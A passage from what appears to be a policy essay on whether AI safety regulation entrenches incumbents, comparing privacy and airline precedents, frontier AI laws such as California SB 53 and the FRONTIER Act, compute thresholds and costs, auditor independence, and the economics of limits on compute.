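Safety here means privacy, which is harder to measure than lead in paint. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) used data from a company that tracked visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR took effect, the company could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers. Those who remained were easier to follow over time, perhaps because many people who refused tracking had previously deleted their cookies and looked like new visitors each time. The regulation therefore gave some people more privacy but did not end tracking.

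Most websites depend on outside suppliers for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed the suppliers used by more than 27,000 popular sites. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer of them for visitors from the European Union. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration rose by 17%. (Concentration here is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, which gives more weight to large firms.)

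*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. All the sites' suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its market share in advertising and analytics. The pattern was similar on sites that the GDPR did not legally cover. One likely reason is that a website may be liable for what its suppliers do with personal data, so a well-known company with many lawyers looks like a safer choice.

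The longer-term evidence is less clear. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Both studies measure how many sites use a supplier, not how much it earns, so they cannot show that Google became more profitable.

Research on other markets has produced mixed results. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new ones then fell by half. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2022) found no significant reduction in new content on European news and media sites compared with American ones.

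The GDPR did restrain large companies, though slowly. In 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion. The EU has also tried to fix the law's problems. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent, a restriction that their smaller competitors do not face. In May 2025, the Commission proposed exempting more small and medium-sized companies from some of the GDPR's record-keeping.

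### A warning from the airlines

In 1938, after fatal crashes and complaints that too much competition was ruining the airlines, the United States gave a federal agency control over entry to the industry. The agency, which soon became the Civil Aeronautics Board, granted existing airlines the routes they already flew. A newcomer had to convince the board that the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. Over the next 40 years, the board let no new company join the major national carriers.

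Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the Civil Aeronautics Board's control, and they often charged far less than regulated airlines for trips of similar length. Congress began to phase out the board's powers in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The Federal Aviation Administration, responsible for safety since 1958, kept its authority. Flying continued to become safer over the following decades, so protecting airlines from new competitors was evidently not necessary for safety.

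An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it asked whether the country needed another frontier developer. It should approve any developer whose model and safeguards meet the standard.

### What separated the better rules from the worse

The most effective rules limited the danger itself. DuPont had to stop making CFCs, and Mattel could not legally sell toys with too much lead, even if its own employees did the testing. A power to block dangerous models would restrain the leading AI developers in a similar way, but an audit that only checked for a written safety plan would not, because every leading developer already has one.

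Competition suffered more when each company had to prove safety separately. The rule on suppliers' tests suggests a way to avoid this in AI. A startup that adapts an audited model for hospitals could rely on the original developer's audit and test only its own changes. This would not always be enough, since further training can remove a model's safeguards, just as a toy made from safe parts can still be a choking hazard. But companies would not have to pay repeatedly for the same test.

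The firewalled laboratories are a more difficult precedent. Tests inside an AI company can be faster and more thorough than an outsider's, but if only the largest companies can qualify to test themselves, they gain an advantage over smaller ones. A regulator could reduce this advantage by paying for startups' outside tests and by sending its own experts unannounced to repeat some of the large companies' tests.

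When a rule makes something scarce, someone earns extra income from the scarcity. Congress foresaw the windfall from limits on CFCs in time to tax it, and permits for compute would raise the same problem. Congress had to pass a second law before the toy regulator could exempt small firms. An AI agency with authority from the start to adjust tests and fees could correct such a mistake in months instead of years.

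### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These cases can't show how often safety laws passed after public alarm mainly protect incumbents. They are well known because somebody gained from them in an interesting way. Economists and reporters would rarely write about a law that reduced a danger without changing who led the market.

Dickinson's examples of laws driven by fear of new technology, which include the printing press, comic books and video games, have a similar problem. Many of these fears look foolish now, so the examples illustrate overreaction well but are a poor sample of all new technologies. Someone who chose leaded gasoline, asbestos and thalidomide could make the opposite case just as easily.

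Even a random sample of three laws would be too small to show how often such laws mainly protect incumbents. If two of the three had done so, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 9% to 99%. The cases also lack a clear comparison. For example, nobody knows how many toymakers would have closed without the 2008 law, given the severe recession and strong competition from cheap imports.

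A better study would list every safety law that Congress passed over, say, 50 years within a year of a widely reported disaster. Researchers would decide in advance what counted as protecting incumbents, then compare how prices, new entrants and injuries changed after each law with how they changed in similar industries that had no new rule. They would also need to include disasters after which Congress did nothing, because leaving a danger unregulated can protect incumbents too.

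## Rules that apply only above a size threshold

Legislators writing rules for frontier AI have mostly exempted small companies from the start, which Congress did not do with toys. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws aimed at the developers of the largest models, and the FRONTIER Act would set similar rules nationwide in the United States. Most of the small custom models that Sacks worries about fall outside all of these rules. Young companies that train dangerous models are harder cases, because a law with a size threshold can easily fail to cover them or cost them too much.

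### The laws side by side

American laws of this kind usually combine a compute test to identify the models they cover with a revenue test to identify the companies that can afford the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, so it takes up three rows of the table. A developer in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Law | Compute test | Revenue or spending test | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
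|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation, large developers only | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Similar, plus registration and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 1, 2027 |
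| EU AI Act, largest models | More than 10²⁵ | None | Notify the European Commission, test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, any frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | None | Report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day | On enactment; incident channel within 180 days |
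| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Same | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | Same | One year after the first body gets a license |

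The federal terms come from the version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Obernolte and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, introduced on July 23. Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed its law, SB 315, shortly before the two representatives published a first draft of their own on June 4. Trahan's office describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as closely related.

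Utah considered a bill with the same compute test and a $500 million revenue tier. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then failed in the Senate after the White House wrote in a letter that it was "categorically opposed". The administration's wish for a single national standard explains the letter better than concern for startups does, because the bill would have exempted almost every startup from its main duties.

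### Would a federal law replace the state ones?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office wrote in July that the clause targets the three state laws, but a court might have to decide whether a law already in force counts as new. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had warned that the June draft could displace the same laws. That draft's preemption would have ended after three years.

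On November 19, Trahan proposed turning the clause into a floor, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The article says she has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may advance the new version without Obernolte.

The floor would matter to some companies. Suppose a developer has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, earns $600 million a year and spends $250 million a year on AI. California requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. The federal bill would not, because the developer's AI spending over 36 months, $750 million, is too low for the large tier. The original clause could therefore leave this company with lighter duties than it has today. With a floor, California's requirement should survive, but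 somebody would have to decide which law is "more protective" when one covers more companies and the other has stricter audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists this among the unsettled questions.

Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argued at a December 1 panel that conflicting state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that his examples included age-verification laws. He may well be right about those, but the frontier laws already spare nearly all small businesses. Companies above the size thresholds would save the most from a single frontier law.

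The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House controlled by Trahan's party.

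### What 10²⁶ operations cost

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American threshold of 10²⁶. Further training would soon take it over the threshold, because California and the federal bill both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

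*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) advised regulators to leave this later training out of the compute total because it usually added only about 1% and was tedious to measure, since customers often repeat it many times on the same model. The first reason is now weaker. Developers devote far more compute to reinforcement learning than they did then, so a law that ignored it would undercount the compute used to train the most capable models.

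Heim and Koessler also calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training at the threshold would take about 526,000 of these chips a week. Nvidia's later H100 is roughly three times as fast, but chips in a large cluster rarely reach their rated speed. At 40% of that speed, training would take about 70 million H100-hours. Rental prices vary with the contract, but at $2.50 an hour the chips would cost $175 million, and each 50-cent change in the hourly price would change the total by $35 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would cost extra.

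A startup that adapts an existing model for hospitals will never spend close to that much on training. A company that does can usually afford $10 million for compliance, about 6% of the cost of this one run. So the compute test exempts most small companies even where a law has no revenue test, at least while training remains this expensive.

### Revenue, spending and laboratories with nothing to sell

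A revenue threshold limits how much of a company's revenue a rule can consume. If a duty costs $10 million a year and begins at $500 million of revenue, a newly covered company pays at most 2% of its revenue, and the share falls as it grows. A startup with $20 million in revenue pays nothing, though without the threshold the same duty would take half its revenue. One extra dollar of revenue can trigger the full $10 million cost, but few companies would stop growing to avoid a 2% cost. They also can't easily avoid it by splitting up, because these laws count affiliates together.

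Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are, though. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell. If a company like this trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to write a safety framework, however capable the model was.

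The June federal draft had the same gap, since its main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies it would have covered. The July bill also counts AI spending, which is a considerable improvement, but it still requires some revenue. A laboratory that spent $3 billion in 36 months and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

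That laboratory would have to report critical incidents, and the secretary of commerce could suspend its work in an emergency. Developers must report on a new model only when they release it, so a laboratory that kept its models to itself would not have to file these reports. It would also be exempt from the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, even though that is where its risks would lie. Dropping the revenue condition from the large tier would close this gap. Companies at the threshold would be spending an average of $333 million a year on AI, so a duty costing $10 million would add about 3%.

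The July test is harsher on some companies that do have sales. Revenue of $50 million over 36 months averages $16.7 million a year, so the same duty could take 60% of a year's revenue. Such a company relies on investors' money, so the cost is more fairly measured against its AI budget, of which it is 3%.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and not on startups. That is mostly accurate, but the bill's lowest tier has no revenue test, and its fines can reach $1 million a day for a company of any size. California avoids this problem by fining only large developers. The federal bill could instead cap a small developer's fines at a percentage of its spending.

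### What happens as training gets cheaper

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls to a third each year. The next table follows a model that starts just above 10²⁶ operations, with the chip price fixed at $2.50 an hour and the compliance cost at $10 million.

| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Cost of the run | Compliance as a share of that cost | Covered at 10²⁶? | Covered at 10²⁵? |
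|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $175 million | 6% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $58 million | 17% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $19 million | 51% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $6.5 million | 154% | No | No |

Two years after a model is trained, matching its capability takes about a ninth of the compute. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ therefore exempts companies that reach that capability later, which is good for competition. But if the original model could help someone make a biological weapon, so could a later $19 million model that falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover that model, but it would also cover companies for which compliance costs half as much as training.

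A revenue or spending test reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Legislators could lower the compute threshold and impose the expensive duties only on rich companies. A small developer would then only have to file a short report and give a warning if something went wrong, and the regulator would at least know that the $19 million model existed. If the report looked worrying, a public agency could pay for the tests, and perhaps only a few models would need them.

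Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower or raise a threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A regulator could raise it if models of a given size turned out to be fairly harmless, if society became better at withstanding attacks, or if cheap chips brought in so many small developers that supervising them all became too costly. The regulator needs the freedom to adjust the threshold as these conditions change.

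Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, although these are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold. Only Congress could lower it, and Congress has not yet passed a law on these models.

European law is more flexible. The Commission can change its threshold as algorithms improve, and can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as how many businesses use it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose the serious risks that its size suggests. The Commission's discretion makes the EU's rule harder to evade, but also gives companies more decisions to lobby about.

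### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an easy first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look, without claiming that it measures danger well. Compute tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer that trains with less compute to avoid the rule usually gets a weaker model. Since compute costs money, the filter also tends to select companies that can afford the extra scrutiny. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results help decide which safeguards the developer needs.

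In the main critique, *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy has come to treat compute as the danger itself, partly because officials can count chips more easily than they can define "weaponization". As a result, they argue, systems that use little compute escape notice. For example, Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware, and researchers built a dataset called Zhousidun to train a model to spot radar and missile parts on naval destroyers.

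Gupta and Reddie's argument about power is more relevant to incumbents. They argue that when a rule depends on assets that a few companies control, those companies can influence what evidence regulators see and which risks they take seriously. Outsiders who can access a model only through its developer's interface can test only what the developer allows. Smaller laboratories and public-interest researchers also often can't afford to comply, they add.

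Much of their evidence concerns export controls and weapons, where a small targeting model is plainly a problem. That evidence is less relevant to a law about general-purpose models, which a legislature can pass alongside separate rules for military technology. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models are dangerous and would rely partly on other laws to address them. The point about compliance costs is also weaker for laws that cover only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, since few public-interest researchers can spend $175 million on a training run.

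Gupta and Reddie's concern about who defines risk is serious, but it stems more from safety frameworks than from the FLOP threshold. A developer that has performed 10²⁶ operations can't argue that it falls below the threshold. It has far more discretion in writing its safety framework, where it chooses which levels of capability count as dangerous and how to test for them. California largely leaves these choices to large developers, but requires them to publish the choices and follow them. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would bring in an outside body to judge whether the biggest developers' safeguards were adequate. Those two provisions would address the concern better than changing the threshold would.

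Gupta and Reddie would replace compute as the main measure with regularly updated tests of what systems can do, which would also cover data and algorithms. Such tests would be better at finding a dangerous small model, but they would come later and someone would have to pay for them. Gupta and Reddie also warn that industry-funded safety tests can let established companies evaluate their own systems. A legislature could use both measures by requiring tests for developers above a compute threshold and basing their obligations on the results.

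### Duties that stop working once a model is public

Open-weight developers can meet most of these duties before they publish a model, by writing a framework, testing the model and hiring an auditor. The FRONTIER Act reflects this by treating the release of a model's weights (its trained parameters) as a substantial modification. A developer that already offered the model through its own website would have to assess the risks again and publish a new report before or when it released the weights.

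After publication, three kinds of duty stop working properly. An emergency order, like one under Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would have no effect on other people's copies. If an auditor recommended a new safeguard, users could ignore the update that added it. The developer would also have trouble noticing misuse on computers it doesn't run, so the government would hear about fewer incidents. Missing one would not break the reporting rule, because the 72 hours start only when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred.

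An emergency order would cover modified versions of a model unless it excluded them. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with the developer. It appears not to bind someone who downloaded the model months earlier and works alone. If the secretary ordered a developer to end all use of a model it had already published, the developer could not comply and could be fined up to $10 million a day. Companies would then have good reason never to publish a large model. The secretary could avoid this by ordering only what the developer can do, such as removing copies from its own servers and asking hosting sites to do the same.

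The duty to protect weights from theft is easier to reconcile with openness, since the FRONTIER Act applies it only to weights that are not public. The EU exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not for models that pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale danger. Meta can therefore publish a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in Europe, but it has to assess and reduce the risks just as developers of closed models do.

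The federal definition of a frontier developer could cover startups that build on open models. Under California's code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. The federal definition omits those words and covers anyone who "has trained" a model above the threshold, counting the original run as well as later fine-tuning. A startup that spent $50,000 adapting a published model might therefore owe incident reports within 72 hours.

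The sponsors probably don't intend this, given what Franklin says about startups. Copying California's wording would resolve it. Another solution is the rule in the European Commission's guidelines that a company that modifies a model generally takes on the original developer's role only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

### Who audits, who pays and who approves the auditor

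The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to hire an outside firm each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. This second check matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. The June draft required every covered company to be audited every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill keeps the six-month maximum between reports only for very large developers.

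In both cases the developer would choose and pay the auditor. For the yearly audit, neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result. A developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more forgiving one the following year. The verification bodies would have more protection against pressure to be lenient because each would need a federal license. To get one, a body would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. The government would revoke the license if the body approved safeguards that turned out to be inadequate.

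A verification body would send its reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide unfavorable findings. If the body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier result, which might be the best protection against an evaluator biased toward the developer.

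Very large developers would not need a verification body until a year after the government had licensed one that could take on a client. The bill gives the under secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for issuing a license, so an administration that disliked the law could keep its strictest duty from taking effect by licensing nobody. Congress could prevent that by having the government carry out the assessments itself until a private body was ready.

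The bodies would also have broad immunity from lawsuits. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. Small evaluators might refuse the work without such protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the immunity would largely remove the incentive R Street admires in insurers, who lose money when something goes wrong, because an evaluator would mainly risk losing its license.

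California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in court. The federal bill instead protects the evaluator and leaves the developer open to lawsuits, which is less attractive to developers but better for victims.

The argument over METR, which Sacks considers too close to Anthropic, shows how hard it is to define independence. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It would probably satisfy the rule for yearly audits, because a donor's shares in Anthropic don't give METR a financial interest in the company. The license for verification bodies has stricter requirements, which also cover an organization's funding, staff and leaders. Whether METR would qualify depends on regulations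 that nobody has written.

Accenture would have trouble passing the same test for the opposite reason, because its reported contract with Anthropic averages $200 million a year. If the definition of independence were strict enough to exclude both organizations, hardly anyone might qualify, because many people who can test a frontier model learned how at the companies that build them.

The government could test Sacks's suspicion by giving a second evaluator the same models from Anthropic and its competitors and seeing whether METR had been more lenient toward Anthropic. Without such evidence, the links justify disclosure and a second opinion, but they don't show that METR's results are wrong. Limiting how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer would address Accenture's conflict more directly.

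Some advocates want the audits to cover more developers. Nat Purser, who criticized the Sanders moratorium, now works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which AP describes as favoring required audits for all frontier developers. Such a requirement would cover the rich laboratory with no revenue. It could also cover the startup that fine-tunes a public model, unless Congress first fixed the definition of a frontier developer.

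### Applying the three questions

The California and New York laws do well on the first question of the working test, whether a rule costs entrants proportionally more. A company with less than $500 million in revenue has light duties, and a $10 million obligation would take about 2% of the revenue of a company just above that threshold. The EU's law does worse because it has no revenue threshold. At the chip price used above, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs $17.5 million, so the same obligation would add 57% to a newcomer's costs but hardly anything to Google's.

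The order is roughly reversed when the rules are ranked by how much they restrain the leading developers. California's $1 million fine is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, and the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the state required them. The law still improves on a voluntary promise, since a company that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty. The EU can fine the same company $1.2 billion. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines could add up to $365 million in a year for a single violation, and the power it provides to suspend a model would matter more than any fine.

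The federal bill could weaken that restraint because a verification body would ask whether a developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with hundreds of millions of users can claim enormous benefits, so it might pass with a model that would fail if a smaller rival had built it. A fixed limit on the acceptable chance of a catastrophe would treat both companies alike, though evaluators would find that chance hard to estimate.

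On the third question, the federal bill could fairly clearly be made easier on entrants and stay just as safe. Congress could adopt California's definition of a frontier developer and scale down the fines for small companies without meaningfully reducing safety. It could also make the bill safer, with little added burden on most startups, by covering well-funded laboratories that have no revenue and letting the regulator lower the compute threshold.

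None of these laws fits Sacks's description well. The state laws require little of entrants and only somewhat more of the leaders, so their main weakness is that they may not prevent much. Europe's threshold is the hardest on newcomers, but its fines are large enough to worry the biggest companies. The worst gaps in the FRONTIER Act mostly benefit companies not yet in the lead, including any well-funded laboratory that trains a powerful model and sells nothing.

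## Limits on compute and who gains from them

A reporting threshold lets a developer use as much compute as it can afford if it accepts certain duties, whereas a limit on compute forces someone to use less. Compute then becomes scarce and its owners can charge more for it, so a limit that voters support because they distrust AI companies could make some of those companies richer. Which ones gain depends on what the government limits and how it allocates the compute that remains.

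### Four kinds of limit

A halt to data center construction directly addresses noise, water use and strain on the grid, but it would be slow to affect dangerous models. An investor quoted in *Le géant de l'IA Anthropic reconnaît une perte nette colossale* (2026), a French report on Anthropic's finances, says that data centers just starting to seek permits would not open before the second half of 2028. A halt imposed in late 2026 would therefore barely affect models trained in 2027.

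Under a freeze, developers could also move existing compute into training, because the same chips can usually train a model or answer users' questions. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 300,000 of them for training. It could switch another 300,000 and double its training compute without a new building. That would leave 400,000 chips for customers, so it would have to turn some customers away or raise prices. A company that thought it was in a race might accept that. A company could also put newer chips in old buildings and get more compute from the same electricity, unless the law banned upgrades, as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would.

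A cap on total compute would also count those newer chips. It would limit how many copies of AI systems could run at once, which matters to people who worry about mass job losses or large groups of agents acting together. But a developer could still shift compute from serving customers to training while staying within the cap.

A cap on each training run addresses the danger that a much larger model will have abilities nobody has prepared for, while still letting developers build data centers and serve customers. Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing such caps through physical limits on the connections between chips. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, while chips that answer different users can work in small groups. Slow connections between the groups would therefore hamper a very large training run much more than ordinary use. They also discuss requiring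 several parties to approve a risky run before it can start. They warn that some methods of controlling compute still need basic research.

Limits on which countries or users can obtain chips, such as export controls, can slow a foreign military or a developer beyond the reach of American law. But a reckless American company that already has plenty of chips could carry on as before.

### A toy model of scarcity

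A toy model with invented numbers shows who gains from a shortage. A unit is a fixed amount of computing power for one year. Demand follows price = 200 − quantity, so buyers want one more unit each time the price falls by 1. Supplying a unit costs 50, including a normal return for investors, and anyone can build more at that cost. Competition pushes the price down to 50, at which buyers want 150 units.

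Now suppose that demand has been growing and only 100 units exist when the government freezes construction. Buyers would still like 150 at the old price, so they bid the price up to 100, where they want only the 100 units available. Each unit still costs 50 to supply, so owners earn an extra 50 per unit, or 50 × 100 = 5,000 in total, which economists call a scarcity rent. A cloud company that owns half of the stock receives 2,500 without building anything, and renters pay double what they would have paid without the freeze.

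Buyers lose 6,250. The owners gain 5,000 of that, and the other 1,250 is the value, above cost, of the 50 units that nobody builds. Someone who thinks that a delay could prevent a catastrophe might consider 1,250 a small loss. The 5,000 is a transfer, so it doesn't make society poorer, but it gives the owners a good reason to lobby to keep the freeze.

### Why a leading developer may lose

Suppose a leading developer rents 40 units of compute and plans to rent 60 next year, which would cost 3,000 without a freeze. Under a freeze, it would pay 4,000 for 40 units at the new price, a third more money for two-thirds of the compute it wanted. The extra 1,000 would go to the cloud company that rents out the units.

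A long contract changes the result. If the developer has already reserved 40 units at 50 each, it still pays 2,000 for them and pays the higher price only for the other 20. The contract is worth 2,000 to the developer, since a newcomer would pay 4,000 for the same compute. The developer, as a large tenant, has captured part of the owner's scarcity rent, and a startup with no contract is worse off than either.

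Anthropic is in both positions. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that total, which may be why EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) gives $900.9 billion. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, report that payments on Anthropic's largest, non-cancellable deals will come due over years and decades. Any of these deals that fix the price would protect Anthropic from part of the increase.

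Limits on compute would protect Anthropic only if its data centers already exist or still get built. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists a $50 billion partnership for sites in Texas and New York, a $35 billion agreement for a data center in Nueces County, Texas, and a $9.1 billion agreement for a campus in Rockdale, Texas. Anthropic has also sought more compute than its main cloud partners were willing to supply, according to the French report.

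The partners that supply Anthropic's computing capacity also sell their own AI models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that they might favor their own products when they allocate that capacity. A shortage would make this more damaging because Anthropic would have fewer alternative suppliers. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, so losses on those shares would offset some of what they gained from renting it computing capacity. According to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, the company named data center moratoria as a risk to its business. Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, reports that Oracle has already invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events beyond a company's control, after opposition and regulatory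 setbacks complicated the power supply for a New Mexico campus intended for OpenAI.

The claim that "AI companies" would profit from a construction freeze is true of some cloud owners but probably not of the two developers that Sacks accuses of seeking regulatory capture.

### Five ways to impose the same limit

The government could also get from 150 units to 100 without a freeze, by giving existing owners a tradable permit for each unit they already run. The price of compute would still rise to 100, and the permit holders would collect the 5,000, much as chemical companies could profit from the ozone allowances. An entrant could also buy a permit for 50 and build a new unit for another 50. If the government instead gave permits to developers according to how much compute they had used in the past, OpenAI and Anthropic would receive much of the rent that otherwise goes to cloud owners.

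If the government auctioned the permits, they would sell for 50 each and the government would collect the 5,000. A startup would still pay 100 for compute, but the auction revenue could fund safety testing or help small developers. Owners would have to buy permits to keep running data centers they had already built, and they would oppose that. An auction covering only new capacity would be easier to pass but would leave owners the rent on their existing units.

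A cap on each training run reduces demand instead of supply. Suppose the largest developers no longer need 50 of the units they would have used for giant runs. Buyers then want 100 units at the original price of 50, so nobody earns a scarcity rent. After the November elections, the analyst Ben Thompson made the similar point that limits on frontier training could reduce hardware costs for Anthropic and OpenAI (reported in Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon, Microsoft and other tech giants close higher after Democrats’ midterm sweep*). However, developers might use the spare chips to serve customers, so total compute could fall by less than 50 units.

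The last design is a levy that rises with size. Suppose large developers and small users each account for half of demand at every price. A levy of 100 per unit on the large developers alone would cut their use from 75 units to 25, while small users would keep their 75 units at a price of 50. Total use would be 100 units, and the government would collect 2,500. But large developers would give up uses worth up to 150 a unit, while small users would keep some worth little more than 50. The value lost would be 2,500, twice as much as under the freeze.

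| Design | Who receives the rent | Does it restrain the leading developer? | Entrants | Ways around it | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction freeze | Owners of existing data centers (5,000) | It slows growth if the developer rents, but does not limit training | Pay 100 and cannot build | Building elsewhere; moving chips into training | Slow and indirect |
| Grandfathered permits | Whoever gets the free permits (5,000) | Only slightly if it receives many permits | Pay 100, or buy a permit and build | Inflating past use to get more permits; building elsewhere | Limits total compute, but not the largest run |
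| Auctioned permits | The government (5,000) | Yes, unless it can outbid everyone else | Pay 100 and bid against richer companies | Hoarding permits; building elsewhere | Same as grandfathered permits, with money for testing |
| Cap on each training run | Nobody | Yes, more than anyone else | Pay 50 and can catch up to the cap | Splitting or hiding runs; better algorithms | Most direct, but weakens over time |
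| Levy rising with size | The government (2,500) | Yes, though it can pay to continue | Pay 50 | Splitting a company; training abroad | Makes large runs expensive without forbidding them |

The training cap does best on the three questions of the working test, and the freeze and the grandfathered permits do worst. But if a developer has already trained a model above the cap, nobody else may match it, so the law protects the leader from competition. Setting the cap at or above the largest existing run would avoid that, but it would also allow everyone to reach today's frontier.

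Better algorithms would also erode the cap, as they erode a reporting threshold. A regulator that wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the cap, which would eventually restrict companies far smaller than today's leaders.

Residents near data centers would gain nothing from a training cap, because the data centers would still be built. This is a political problem for safety advocates who hope to use local anger, since a training cap is the design that best targets dangerous models but does the least for the protesters.

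### The pauses in New York and Texas

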